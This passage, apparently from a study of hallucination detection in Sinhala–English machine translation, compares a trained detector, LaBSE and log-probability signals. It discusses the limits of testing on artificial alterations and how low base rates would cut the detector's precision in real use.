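The last row has the weights that worked best on separate validation data. The detector contributed nearly all of the performance, LaBSE slightly improved the ranking, and log-probability added nothing. Weighting the signals equally worked worse than using the detector alone.

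This comparison favours the detector, because it was trained on the same kinds of alteration that appear in the test. Some of these alterations can also be detected from the English alone, since a version of the detector trained without any Sinhala still reached an F1 of 0.622 on single labels and an AUROC of 85.0 on whole sentences. A real hallucination may read perfectly well and contain no such clues. Log-probability was probably at a disadvantage, because none of the sentences was the scoring model's own translation from Sinhala. On the natural German–English hallucinations, the translating model's log-probability did far better than a detector trained on artificial errors.

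Nobody has yet shown that the Sinhala results carry over to natural hallucinations. In the study's test on real translations, the three signals often disagreed. All three flagged 134 of the 433 sentences the detector marked as suspicious for the weakest of the eight systems, and 6 of 51 for the smaller NLLB model. Without human labels, we can't tell from this agreement how many of the alarms were correct.

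The base rate would also be very different. Half of the test sentences were altered, and the detector's precision on the test set was 0.949, with false alarms on about 5 per cent of the faithful sentences. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same in ordinary use and 1 translation in 1,000 were a hallucination, only about 2 per cent of the sentences it flagged would be hallucinations. A Sinhala reader would have to label the flagged sentences and a random sample of the rest to measure its actual performance.
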